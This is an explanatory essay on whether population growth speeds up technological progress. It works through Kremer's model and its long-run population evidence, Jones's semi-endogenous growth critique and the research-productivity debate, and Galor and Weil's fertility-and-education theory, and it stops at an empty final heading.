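# Does population growth speed up technology? Jones's and Galor and Weil's challenges to Kremer's model

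## Kremer's model and the long-run population record

Economists have long disagreed about how population growth affects living standards. Thomas Malthus argued at the end of the eighteenth century that people multiply until they press against the food supply, so a larger population leaves less for each person. In the twentieth century, Simon Kuznets and Julian Simon stressed that a larger population also contains more potential inventors. In 1993, Michael Kremer combined the two views in a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* and tested it against estimates of world population going back a million years. He concluded that population and technology had raised each other at an accelerating rate for most of human history. Charles Jones objected that growth since the Second World War does not fit the simplest form of the model. Kremer had also assumed, without explaining why,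 that richer parents began to have fewer children, and Oded Galor and David Weil later supplied a reason.

### From shared ideas to accelerating growth

Kremer starts from nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves it fully available to everyone else. Any number of families can bake bread by the same method, for example, so inventing the method costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a million. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

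Kremer's model also makes the Malthusian assumption that population grows when income per person is above some level ȳ and shrinks when income is below it. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the old standard of living. The level ȳ need not be bare physical subsistence, and Kremer allows it to differ between countries according to their incentives for having children.

The algebra is short. Let A be the level of technology and p the population, and let the amount of land be fixed and equal to one. Output is

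Y = A × p^α

where α is the exponent on labour and 1 − α the exponent on land. Dividing by p gives income per person, y = A / p^(1−α), which falls as people crowd onto the land. The simple model holds income at ȳ at all times, so technology alone determines how many people there are:

p = (A / ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3, and a doubling of A multiplies the population by eight. In terms of growth rates, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. The equation for inventions is simpler still. With g standing for research productivity per person,

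growth rate of A = g × p

Putting the two together gives Kremer's central result:

growth rate of p = [g / (1 − α)] × p

In Kremer's equation, the feedback between population and ideas makes the growth rate of population proportional to its level. If technology improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to population, population would grow exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. In Kremer's equation, each doubling of the population also doubles its growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes a thousand years, the next takes five hundred and the one after that two hundred and fifty. An endless series of such intervals adds up to only two thousand years, so the equation, taken literally, yields an infinite population at a finite date.

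Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had extrapolated to such a date in 1960, without an economic model. Willms recounts in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted a curve of this type to 24 published estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The curve ran to infinity in 2026, and they named the day as Friday, 13 November. They chose the day as a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday, and Time reported that he did not really believe population would become infinite. By Willms's account, world population in 1994 was above the curve. Growth then slowed, and in 2023 the world had about 8.06 billion people.

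Kremer argues that the relevant population is everyone whose ideas can eventually reach one another, so his model is consistent with populous countries often having been poor and technically backward. Belgium, for example, had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology invented anywhere. He also lets research productivity rise with income, so population growth that lowers income could in principle reduce invention. With land's exponent at one third, which he considers generous, a sudden increase in population would reduce invention only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. This matters little over the long run, because in a Malthusian regime income per person stays roughly constant while population grows.

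### The fuller model

Kremer did not think population would become infinite. The outcome is different in the fuller version of his model because population takes time to respond to income. To keep income per person constant, population must grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. As population rises, technology improves faster, so population must grow faster too, and it does so only if people are somewhat better off. Income per person therefore rises slowly even while the Malthusian mechanism is working.

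Kremer then assumes that population growth rises with income up to some level y* and falls beyond it. Once technology improves too fast for even the maximum rate of population growth to keep pace, income per person rises more quickly and passes y*, after which population growth slows. The result is a demographic transition, the historical fall in death rates and then in birth rates after which richer societies have fewer children. In his figures, world population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and was down to 1.8 percent in the 1980s.

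So Kremer's model included a demographic transition from the start, and the slowdown of recent decades does not by itself refute it. But he assumed the shape of the transition instead of deriving it from the model. He cited surveys showing that fertility now falls with income, and theories that attributed the fall to the rising value of parents' time or to education. Parents in his model do not choose how many children to have. He did derive that the feedback would eventually push incomes to the turning point, assuming one exists.

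### A million years of population estimates

To test the central equation, Kremer divided the record from one million BC to 1990 into 37 periods and regressed the average growth rate in each on population at its start. He took the figures from 10,000 BC to 1900 from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), earlier ones from Edward Deevey, and most later ones from the United Nations. If technology had advanced independently of population, the coefficient on population would be zero and the intercept positive. Kremer found a coefficient of 0.524 (standard error 0.026), which means that each additional billion people went with about half a percentage point more growth a year. The intercept was indistinguishable from zero, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates (R² = 0.92). With that coefficient, a population starting at the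 1960 level of 3.02 billion would become infinite in about 2023, close to von Foerster's date.

The estimate is fairly stable. Dropping everything before 200 BC gives 0.537. Three series by other historians and demographers give 0.522, 0.497 and 0.816, the last from only five observations. Separate regressions for Europe, China and India also show growth rising with population. When Kremer estimated the power of population to which growth is proportional, which is 1 in the simple model, he got values between 0.9 and 1.4.

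Still, the high R² depends heavily on the last two centuries. Growth rates before 1700 were all tiny, and a line that passes near zero at one end and through the twentieth century at the other will fit well whatever happened in between. Kremer acknowledged that fluctuations at the end of the sample drive the unweighted regression. The relationship loses statistical significance if the data end during the decline of Rome, or after the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. Chance fluctuations average out over long periods, and when those periods are given more weight, population is significant at every stopping date after 4000 BC, though R² falls to 0.62. Kremer also noted that average population growth rose from less than 0.00073 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC to 0.037 percent between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and 0.073 percent from then to 1600.

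Population and technology rise together in Kremer's model, so a correlation over time cannot establish that people caused the acceleration. Earlier technology may instead have led to more technology, with population growing as a result. Kremer therefore looked for places that had started with similar technology and then lost contact with one another.

### Regions cut off by the sea

When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island nearby. If these regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people. Under Kremer's model, the larger regions should therefore have invented more and had better technology and denser populations by 1500.

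| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² | Density in Kremer's calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.2 million | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | – |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by area. The Americas had agriculture, cities and elaborate calendars, while the people of mainland Australia were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and the means of making fire. Archaeological evidence shows that they had once made bone tools but lost the skill. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if technology were unrelated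 to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

The predicted ordering is more convincing than the predicted magnitudes. To reproduce the Old World's density, Kremer had to set g/(1−α) more than six times as high as his regression suggests. At that value, the Old World would have been growing by nearly 1.4 percent a year in 1500, while the world growth rate in his table is 0.25 percent. The predicted density of the Americas is also less than a sixth of the estimated density. Kremer suggested that the population of 10,000 BC may have been larger than the estimate he used, and that sub-Saharan Africa should perhaps count as a separate region because it had little contact across the Sahara. With both changes, the predicted American density rises to about 0.2.

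The 1-in-24 figure is also open to doubt because it rests on the assumption that land area affected technology only through the number of inventors. Larger landmasses also have more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and that alone could produce the same ranking. Five regions are too few to tell the two explanations apart.

### The ancient numbers

Ben Garfinkel criticizes the time series in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), for which he went back to the sources of the premodern estimates. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but disputes that this continued a long-standing trend. He argues that a one-off change from slow agricultural growth to fast industrial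 growth fits the evidence at least as well. He also fitted an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to a power of population, using only figures up to 1700, and estimated that power at between about −0.2 and 0.5. A power of zero would mean ordinary exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model requires a power of 1. Garfinkel put little weight on the result because the data are so poor.

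Kremer had anticipated such complaints. He argued that random errors work against his hypothesis, because if a historian underestimates population at some date, growth from that date looks too fast, and low population appears to go with high growth. He added that early growth rates were so close to zero that even large proportional errors in them are small in absolute terms. And if McEvedy and Jones had filled gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, this would also have hidden any acceleration.

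Timothy Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, gives reason to doubt that the errors are so harmless. He examined how McEvedy and Jones produced their numbers and found that their pre-1500 figures for most countries are little more than guesses. The atlas has population exactly doubling between the years 1 and 1000 in 35 percent of countries. McEvedy and Jones often inferred population from the kind of economy they believed a place had, so using those estimates to measure technology is partly circular. Guinnane also shows that their rounding produces errors that depend on population size, contrary to the usual statistical assumption. The rounding probably matters less for Kremer, who used mainly world totals, than for studies that compare countries.

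The estimate for the year 1 matters much more. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 170 million and, as Guinnane notes, defended the figure partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they had in mind. John Durand's range, which Kremer used in one of his checks, has a midpoint of 300 million. If that replaces the 170 million and the other figures stay the same, growth no longer accelerates: it averages about 0.043 percent a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, then 0.037 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Kremer's point about exponential interpolation holds for estimates filled in between two known dates, but a low guess for the year 1 makes earlier growth look slower and later growth look faster, which favours his hypothesis.

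Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, conceded most of this but drew a different conclusion. He wrote that without the figure for the year 1, there is very little evidence for or against acceleration between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He would therefore default to continuous but noisy acceleration, which needs fewer assumptions than a series of separate growth regimes. Garfinkel thinks the regimes have independent support. Farming societies grew by clearing land and spreading crops and draft animals, while industrial ones have had fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Christiano answered that the longer the list of causes, the harder it is to see why they should all have changed at once. Garfinkel replied that historians generally believe they did change within the same few centuries, even if nobody has satisfactorily explained why.

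A recent fit to the population record partly supports both Kremer and his critics. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC and faster-than-exponential growth after that, as Kremer would expect. But no single curve fits the whole period, because from around 1693 each additional billion people goes with about four times as much extra growth as before. Kremer had found hints of such a break at 1800 when he ended his sample in 1960, and he thought a rise in research productivity per person was a plausible cause. Yakovenko takes his early figures from a database that draws on McEvedy and Jones, so his curve for the ancient period relies on their guesses.

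### When English productivity began to grow

Wages offer an alternative to the population guesses, at least for England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity there from 1250 to 1870. By their Malthusian reasoning, if land and technology are fixed, wages fall when population rises and rise when it falls, so the economy moves back and forth along a single curve relating the two. The Black Death and later plagues halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose steeply. By 1630 population and wages were both back almost exactly at their 1300 levels, which could not have happened if productivity had grown much in between. After that, wages and population moved off the old curve together.

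They estimate no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. This looks like a break that came before the Industrial Revolution. The estimate of no growth before 1600 does not rule out the slow early growth in Kremer's model. His population figures for 1200 to 1500 imply productivity growth of about 0.4 percent a decade, which is within their margin of error around zero. The jump after 1600 is harder for his model to explain. World population in his table doubled between 1300 and 1750, from 360 to 720 million, so under the proportional rule productivity growth should also have doubled, to around 0.8 percent a decade. England's productivity growth was more than twice that. A defender of Kremer can say that England was one country drawing on ideas from many, and that a theory about the whole world should not have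 to explain which country's growth sped up first.

The same wage and population figures also bear on the Malthusian assumption. Real wages in England rose by 161 percent between 1270 and 1440. Bouscasse and colleagues' main estimate is that this added only about 3 percentage points a decade to population growth, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimated response is larger and clearly positive when they allow for changes in the number of days people worked. Even so, England needed more than a century to make up half of the population lost in a plague. This is much closer to Kremer's fuller model, in which incomes can stay above their old level for generations before population catches up, than to his simple model, in which population adjusts instantly.

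## Jones's objection from postwar research and productivity data

Kremer had no direct measure of technology, so he inferred it from population. For the decades after the Second World War, economists have separate statistics on research and productivity, so they can check whether more research went with faster technological progress. Jones did this in 1995 for four rich countries and found that the number of researchers had grown several times over, but productivity growth had not risen.

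### The assumption Jones attacked

Jones was not aiming at Kremer. He was criticising models that Paul Romer, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt had published in the early 1990s. In these models, firms pay for research because new ideas are profitable, and the ideas make the economy grow. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, traced their main predictions to one equation for how researchers produce ideas. Its general form, the idea production function, is

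new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and δ is a constant. The duplication parameter λ measures how much total research output rises with the number of researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, while a lower λ means some of them repeat each other's work. The spillover parameter φ measures how existing knowledge affects new research. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

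Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^(1−φ)

The models Jones criticised set φ to exactly 1. A then drops out of the right-hand side, so a thousand researchers raise technology by the same percentage every year, however advanced it already is. Kremer's simple model has the same form, but with the whole population in place of the researchers.

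Romer and the others assumed a constant population, so growth in their models is steady. If the population grows and a fixed share of people do research, growth speeds up without limit, because a larger population permanently raises the growth rate of income per person. This is called a strong scale effect. A subsidy that permanently increases the number of researchers also permanently raises growth in these models, which is an attractive result for policy.

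### Five times the researchers

Between 1950 and the late 1980s, the number of scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in the United States rose from under 200,000 to almost a million. In Japan it rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Jones compared these figures with the growth rate of total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. That rate showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany and fell in France and Japan. If growth were proportional to the number of researchers, a fivefold increase would have raised growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent.

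Jones also fitted a trend to American income per person from 1880 to 1929 and extended it to 1987. The forecast was only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.91 percent from 1950 to 1987. Jones's margin of error is wide enough that growth could have roughly doubled, but even that would be far less than the increase in the number of researchers would imply.

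Research expanded in all four countries, so the problem remains even if we treat them as a single economy. A defender of the older models could argue for treating them that way, as Kremer would, because countries also use ideas from abroad. Some other force might have cancelled out the extra research, but it would have had to strengthen exponentially for decades at just the right pace. Jones found that kind of explanation too contrived.

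Jones's objection applies only to recent growth. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, accepted that the evidence from before the twentieth century is consistent with accelerating growth, and noted that Kremer had found the same evidence consistent with Jones's own equation.

### Growth with φ below 1

In a companion paper, *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) kept Romer's profit-seeking research but let φ be less than 1, so that growth no longer had to accelerate. A^(1−φ) in the denominator then rises as technology advances, so a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth.

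For growth to stay constant, L^λ and A^(1−φ) must rise at the same rate. The first grows at λ times the growth rate of the number of researchers, and the second at 1 − φ times the growth rate of technology. Researchers cannot outgrow the population forever, so in the long run their number grows at the population growth rate, n. Therefore

long-run growth rate of A = λn / (1 − φ)

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Deliberate research produces the growth, but population growth sets its long-run rate.

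If λ = 1 and φ = 1/2, long-run technology growth is twice population growth, so a population growing at 1 percent a year sustains technology growth of 2 percent a year. For simplicity, we ignore land and assume that income per person rises in proportion to technology.

If the population suddenly doubles and then continues to grow at 1 percent, technology growth jumps from 2 to 4 percent because there are twice as many researchers. It then declines as A rises, to about 2.7 percent after 70 years and eventually back to 2 percent. Income per person ends up four times as high as it would have been without the extra people, because A^(1/2) has to double to match the doubling of L. With this weak scale effect, a larger population raises the level of income per person but not its long-run growth rate. A permanent research subsidy has the same kind of effect.

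If instead the population stops growing, technology growth falls from 2 percent to 1 percent after 100 years, and to half a percent after another 200. Technology keeps improving, but no longer exponentially. With φ = 1, the same constant population would have sustained 2 percent growth forever.

The example also shows that each researcher can find more ideas as technology grows even when φ is below 1. At φ = 1/2, a fourfold rise in technology doubles the number of ideas each researcher finds in a year. But those ideas add to a stock that is four times as large, so each researcher's percentage contribution is half what it was. The number of ideas per researcher falls as technology grows only if φ is negative.

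### More products for more people

Many growth theorists disliked the conclusions that research policy cannot change long-run growth and that growth depends on an ever larger population. Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, proposed a different fix, and Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Howitt developed similar models. They kept φ = 1 but applied it to each product line separately. A larger population has more people who might start a business with a new product, so it has more product lines. Suppose a thousand researchers work on a hundred lines, or ten per line. If the population doubles, two thousand researchers work on two hundred lines, so there are still ten per line and growth stays the same.

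These models fit Jones's data but don't lead to his conclusions. In them, growth depends on the share of people who do research, so a research subsidy can raise growth permanently, and growth can continue with a constant population. A larger population still has a weak scale effect, because consumers benefit from the greater variety of products it brings.

Jones replied that the repair works only if the number of product lines is exactly proportional to population. If the number of lines is p^β, where p is population, and a fixed share of people do research, then the number of researchers per line is proportional to p^(1−β). If β is below 1, this number rises as population grows, and growth accelerates as in the older models. If β is above 1, it falls, and the growth that remains is proportional to population growth, as in Jones's model. So the repair requires both β and φ to equal 1, which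 Jones later called a "double knife-edge".

Over a century or two, though, the product-line models may be accurate enough if the two parameters are merely close to 1. At β = 0.9, doubling the population raises research per line by only 7 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it by 26 percent. Jones accepted that the models would describe growth well if both parameters were close to 1, and that only measurement could show whether they were.

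Jones's own model also needs an exact proportionality, because it requires population to keep growing exponentially. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), he defends this by arguing that people, like dividing cells, reproduce in proportion to their number. He sees no comparable reason for new ideas to be proportional to old ones. His argument about reproduction explains why population growth is naturally a percentage rate, but not why that rate should stay above zero.

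### Ha and Howitt's case against Jones

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, used the same kind of evidence against Jones's model. If growth depends on how fast the number of researchers rises, slower growth in that number should eventually slow productivity growth. After 1953, the growth rate of the research workforce fell to less than a third of its earlier level, both in the United States and in the five largest rich economies together. Yet American productivity growth showed no overall trend between 1950 and 2000, although it slowed from the mid-1960s to 1975 before picking up again. R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 percent of American output from 1957 to 2000, roughly the constant share that the product-line models require for steady growth.

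Ha and Howitt then tested how well each model forecast productivity. They fitted both to data ending in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then used the actual research figures for later years to predict productivity up to 2000. Jones's model had an average error of 8.51, against 4.35 for the product-line model, and did better in only one of twelve comparisons. It kept predicting a slowdown while productivity growth was rising. Jones's model also implies a stable long-run relationship between the level of research and the level of productivity, but Ha and Howitt found none.

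These results are weaker than they look. Over the whole period, neither model fitted much better than a straight line. Ha and Howitt's best estimate of φ in Jones's model ranged from −5.2 to the limiting value of 1, depending on the restrictions they imposed, so fifty years of national data give only a very imprecise estimate. Excluding military and space research also changes the trends. The civilian research share of output rises steadily, contrary to what the product-line models predict, and the growth rate of the civilian research workforce no longer falls significantly. Ha and Howitt argue against excluding that spending because much of the computer and aircraft industries grew out of military research. They add that Jones's model still forecasts worse than the other model when it is excluded.

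Jones can also explain steady productivity growth without assuming that the economy had reached its long-run growth rate. He attributes only about 20 percent of American growth since 1950 to population growth. The rest came from more education, better use of workers and other resources, and a rising share of people in research worldwide. None of these can continue indefinitely, but one after another they could keep growth above its long-run rate for decades. Ha and Howitt answer that if the adjustment takes half a century or more, the long-run prediction is of little use for policy and cannot be tested with the available data.

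Their sample also ended during the productivity boom of the late 1990s. Growth slowed in the following years, as Jones's model had predicted, although the 2008 financial crisis may have contributed.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked at individual technologies and firms as well as the whole economy, because national totals could not show whether research was becoming less productive within each product line. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research was meant to improve, divided by the effective number of researchers. They usually calculated that number by dividing research spending by the average earnings of highly educated workers. If φ = 1, research productivity should stay constant.

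In the United States as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of the fall came from the rise in effort, and the rest, a factor of less than two, came from slower growth in the economy's overall productivity. Computer chips are the clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

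| Area | Period | Change in research productivity per year | Implied 1 − φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
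| Sales of listed firms | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The crops have two figures because Bloom and colleagues calculated research productivity in two ways. The last column is the annual fall in research productivity divided by the growth rate of the technology, assuming λ = 1. Research productivity in computer chips fell quickly because companies greatly expanded research, not because progress there was unusually hard to sustain. Chip density grew by about 35 percent a year, so 1 − φ is only 0.2.

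The economy-wide figure of 3.4 puts φ at −2.4. Jones later used a rounder estimate of about 3, which puts φ near −2. If these estimates are right, population matters much less than in the worked example. Population growth of 1 percent would sustain technology growth of only about 0.3 percent, and doubling the population would eventually raise technology by about a quarter. Uncertainty about duplication makes little difference to these figures, because when productivity growth is steady the method measures (1 − φ)/λ, and the long-run effect of population depends on the same ratio.

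The evidence from single technologies counts against the product-line models, in which research productivity within a line does not fall. But the number of firms working on corn or chips may also have grown, leaving research within each firm constant. Bloom and colleagues checked this with listed American companies. Among 469 firms they could follow across three decades, research effort nearly quadrupled on average and research productivity fell by a factor of 9.2, with productivity rising in only about 12 percent of firms. But listed firms are unusually large, and sales can grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to research. Bloom and colleagues also acknowledge that all the extra research might have gone into improving existing products while a constant number of researchers kept creating new ones at a steady rate, though they think this is unlikely in a growing population.

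### Are ideas or growth getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues measured ideas by their apparent effect on productivity, sales or crop yields. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that growth also depends on regulation, competition and many other factors, so weak growth does not show that research has become less productive. They also object that the method can fit any data if φ may differ between sectors and periods. They matched patents to American private-sector firms from 1977 onwards and examined separately how research leads to patents and how patents relate to growth.

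Across all firms, patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among listed companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues had studied, but rose even there when weighted by citations or novelty. When a firm raised its R&D spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by about 0.26 percent at the start of the period and 0.48 percent at the end. The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. At firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster, sales per worker grew about 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. The decline from the 1990s onwards was in the growth that patents, firm size and firm age could not explain.

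These are correlations, and many useful ideas never become patents. Fort and colleagues also suggest that part of the unexplained decline may be a loss of spillovers, with firms gaining less from ideas that others discover. Kremer and Jones are both concerned with these shared benefits. If spillovers shrink, research can contribute less to the economy as a whole even while a firm's own patents and sales remain strong.

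How far the patent evidence contradicts Jones depends on how much a typical patent adds to technology. Bloom and colleagues define one idea as whatever raises productivity by a given percentage. If a typical patent does that, more patents per dollar means that research productivity has not fallen, and φ is not below 1. If a typical patent instead adds a fixed amount to technology, Jones's equation predicts more patents per dollar for any φ between 0 and 1, as in the worked example. The finding would then count against his estimate of −2 but not against semi-endogenous growth. Patents have become more valuable to the firms that own them, which suggests that they have not become trivial but does not show how much each adds to technology as a whole.

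Ekerdt and Wu, in a 2024 paper cited by Fort and colleagues, offer a different reason for the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured. They argue that average research productivity falls temporarily when more workers with differing abilities move from production into research. If this effect accounts for much of the postwar decline, the low estimates of φ partly reflect who became a researcher and exaggerate how much harder discovery has become.

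## Galor and Weil's theory of fertility, education and the escape from stagnation

In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on population growth, so it matters why parents in rich countries stopped having large families. Kremer simply assumed that population growth falls once income passes a certain level. In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1997; final version 2000), Galor and Weil traced the shift to smaller families to the speed of technological progress. They argued that when technology changes quickly, schooling pays better, and parents who want educated children have fewer of them.

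### Three regimes

Galor and Weil divide economic history into three regimes. The first is the Malthusian regime of Kremer's model, in which income per person is roughly constant. They cite estimates that income per person in Europe did not grow between 500 and 1500.

In the Post-Malthusian regime, technology improves fast enough to raise income per person, but higher income still makes the population grow faster. Total output in Europe grew by 0.3 percent a year between 1500 and 1700 and by 0.6 percent between 1700 and 1820. Population growth absorbed about two thirds of that growth in both periods, so income per person grew by only 0.1 percent a year in the first and 0.2 percent in the second.

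In the Modern Growth regime, population growth slows and most of the extra output becomes higher income per person. Population growth in Western Europe was 40 percent as large as output growth in 1820–1870, but only 20 percent as large in 1929–1990. Fertility peaked in England and Wales in 1871 and in Germany in 1875. Average schooling in England and Wales rose from 2.3 years for people born in 1801–1805 to 5.2 years for those born in 1852–1856 and 9.1 years for those born around 1900.

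### How parents choose

Each parent in the model has one unit of time to divide between paid work and children. Parents care about their own consumption and about the total future earnings of their children, which they can raise by having more children or by educating each one better. Economists call this the quantity-quality trade-off. Every child takes a share τq of the parent's time, plus τe for each unit of schooling, e. Parents who can afford more than subsistence spend a fixed share γ of their time on children, so

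children per parent = γ / (τq + τe × e)

Suppose γ = 0.3 and τq = τe = 0.15. Without schooling, each parent has 0.3 / 0.15 = 2 children. One unit of schooling doubles the time each child takes, so the number of children falls to 1. Each child in the model has a single parent, so the population doubles every generation without schooling and stays constant with one unit of it.

Above subsistence, higher wages have no effect on this choice. They allow parents to afford more children but also make time away from work more costly, and the two effects cancel out. Poorer parents, however, must first earn enough to survive. Suppose subsistence costs 70 and a parent's potential income, meaning what they would earn by working all the time, is 82. The parent has to work about 85 percent of the time, which leaves 15 percent for children. With a potential income of 100, the parent can survive by working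 70 percent of the time and spend the full 30 percent on children.

| Potential income | Schooling per child | Time spent on children | Children per parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 0 | 15% | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 22% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 30% | 1.0 |

As income rises to 100, parents gain time for children faster than schooling uses it up, so births rise even though each child is better educated. Above 100, only schooling affects births, and they fall. This fits the history in Guinnane's *The Historical Fertility Transition* (2011), which reports that fertility rose with income before the transition but that the relationship today is zero or negative.

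Parents in Galor and Weil's model pay for schooling because technology is changing faster, and higher wages alone would not lead them to do so. Galor and Weil took this link between technological change and schooling from the economist Theodore Schultz. Children can learn farming by watching their parents if methods stay the same for generations, but when methods keep changing, the parents' experience loses value and education helps people judge the new methods. During India's green revolution, for example, new farm technology raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled.

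The model also has a minimum rate of technological change, below which parents give their children no schooling. In the example, the first hundredth of a unit of schooling raises the cost of each child by 1 percent, so parents have 1 percent fewer children. This is worthwhile only if the schooling raises each child's earning power by more than 1 percent, which it does not do when technology changes slowly.

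### The take-off

In Galor and Weil's model, technology improves faster when people are better educated or more numerous, and it improves somewhat even without schooling. Suppose parents start educating their children once technology improves by more than 5 percent per generation, and 300 million unschooled people improve it by 3 percent. Population and technology then gradually speed up each other's growth, as in Kremer's model.

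If 600 million people can improve technology by slightly more than 5 percent without schooling, parents begin to educate their children when the population reaches that size. Educated children improve technology faster, which makes schooling more valuable to the next generation. An economy without schooling is then no longer in equilibrium, and education and technological progress raise each other until both settle at a much higher level.

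Kremer's scale effect therefore starts the take-off in Galor and Weil's model. Without a growing population, technology would never change fast enough to make schooling worthwhile. Once schooling is worthwhile, education speeds up technological change further and eventually brings births down.

Taken literally, the model does not produce the slow rise in European incomes after 1500. Parents with potential incomes of 82 and 90 both earn 70, because they spend the rest of their time on children. Galor and Weil explain that this happens only because parents in the model teach their children themselves, which does not count as output. If parents paid for schools instead, measured income would rise.

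The model also makes no firm prediction about population growth in the modern regime. As long as population keeps growing, education and technological progress keep rising. Galor and Weil note that the outcome would be more stable under Jones's specification, where technology growth depends on the growth rate of population rather than its size. Population and technology would then settle at constant growth rates. If population growth fell below its steady rate, technology growth would slow, the return to schooling would fall, and parents would have more children again.

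Galor and Weil acknowledge that the take-off might not need population growth. If the return to schooling depends on how advanced technology is rather than how fast it changes, even a constant population would eventually reach the point where schooling is worthwhile. They reject this version because it implies that new technology has favoured skilled workers throughout history, whereas parts of the Industrial Revolution favoured unskilled ones. But rising education and falling births are consistent with either version, so evidence about families cannot show that population growth was the trigger.

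Comparing countries does not settle the matter either. In 1700 China had 138 million people and the United Kingdom 8.5 million, yet Britain industrialised first. When Snowdon raised this in an interview, *Towards a Unified Theory of Economic Growth* (2008), Galor agreed that China would have been more likely to industrialise first if the two countries had been otherwise alike. He described his theory as a skeleton to which historians can add differences in institutions, culture and policy. That is reasonable, but it means the theory alone predicts little about which country should industrialise first. Using a quantitative model of England, Foreman-Peck and Zhou (2020) attribute the escape from stagnation to the population losses that followed the Black Death rather than to population growth, though they agree that rising education later reduced family size.

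Galor and Weil did not expect the population trigger to apply to countries developing today, which can import technology invented elsewhere. In *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations*, Galor (2026) argues that growth in such countries has depended more on acquiring skills and reducing fertility than on invention.

### Technology and population before 1500

If the Malthusian regime existed, countries with better technology should have had more people but not higher incomes per person. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, tested this for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. They measured technology mainly by how long ago a country's inhabitants had taken up farming, since early farmers had a head start in writing, metalworking and transport.

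For 1500, Ashraf and Galor had both population and income estimates for 31 countries. A 1 percent longer history of farming went with 1.34 percent higher population density but only 0.16 percent higher income per person, and the income effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The corresponding effects of better land were 0.58 percent on density and 0.04 percent on income. In a larger sample, they used the number of wild plants and animals suitable for domestication to isolate differences in when farming began. The estimated effect on density was larger, which makes it less likely that some other advantage explains both early farming and dense population.

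Because the sample has so few countries, the true effect on income could be as high as about 0.4, but even that is less than a third of the estimated effect on density. A bigger problem is that the population figures come from McEvedy and Jones's atlas, so some of the link between early farming and density may reflect the guesses behind the atlas. The test also covers only half of the feedback between population and ideas, namely whether technology increased population. Ashraf and Galor point out that Kremer had examined the other direction.

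### Why birth rates fell

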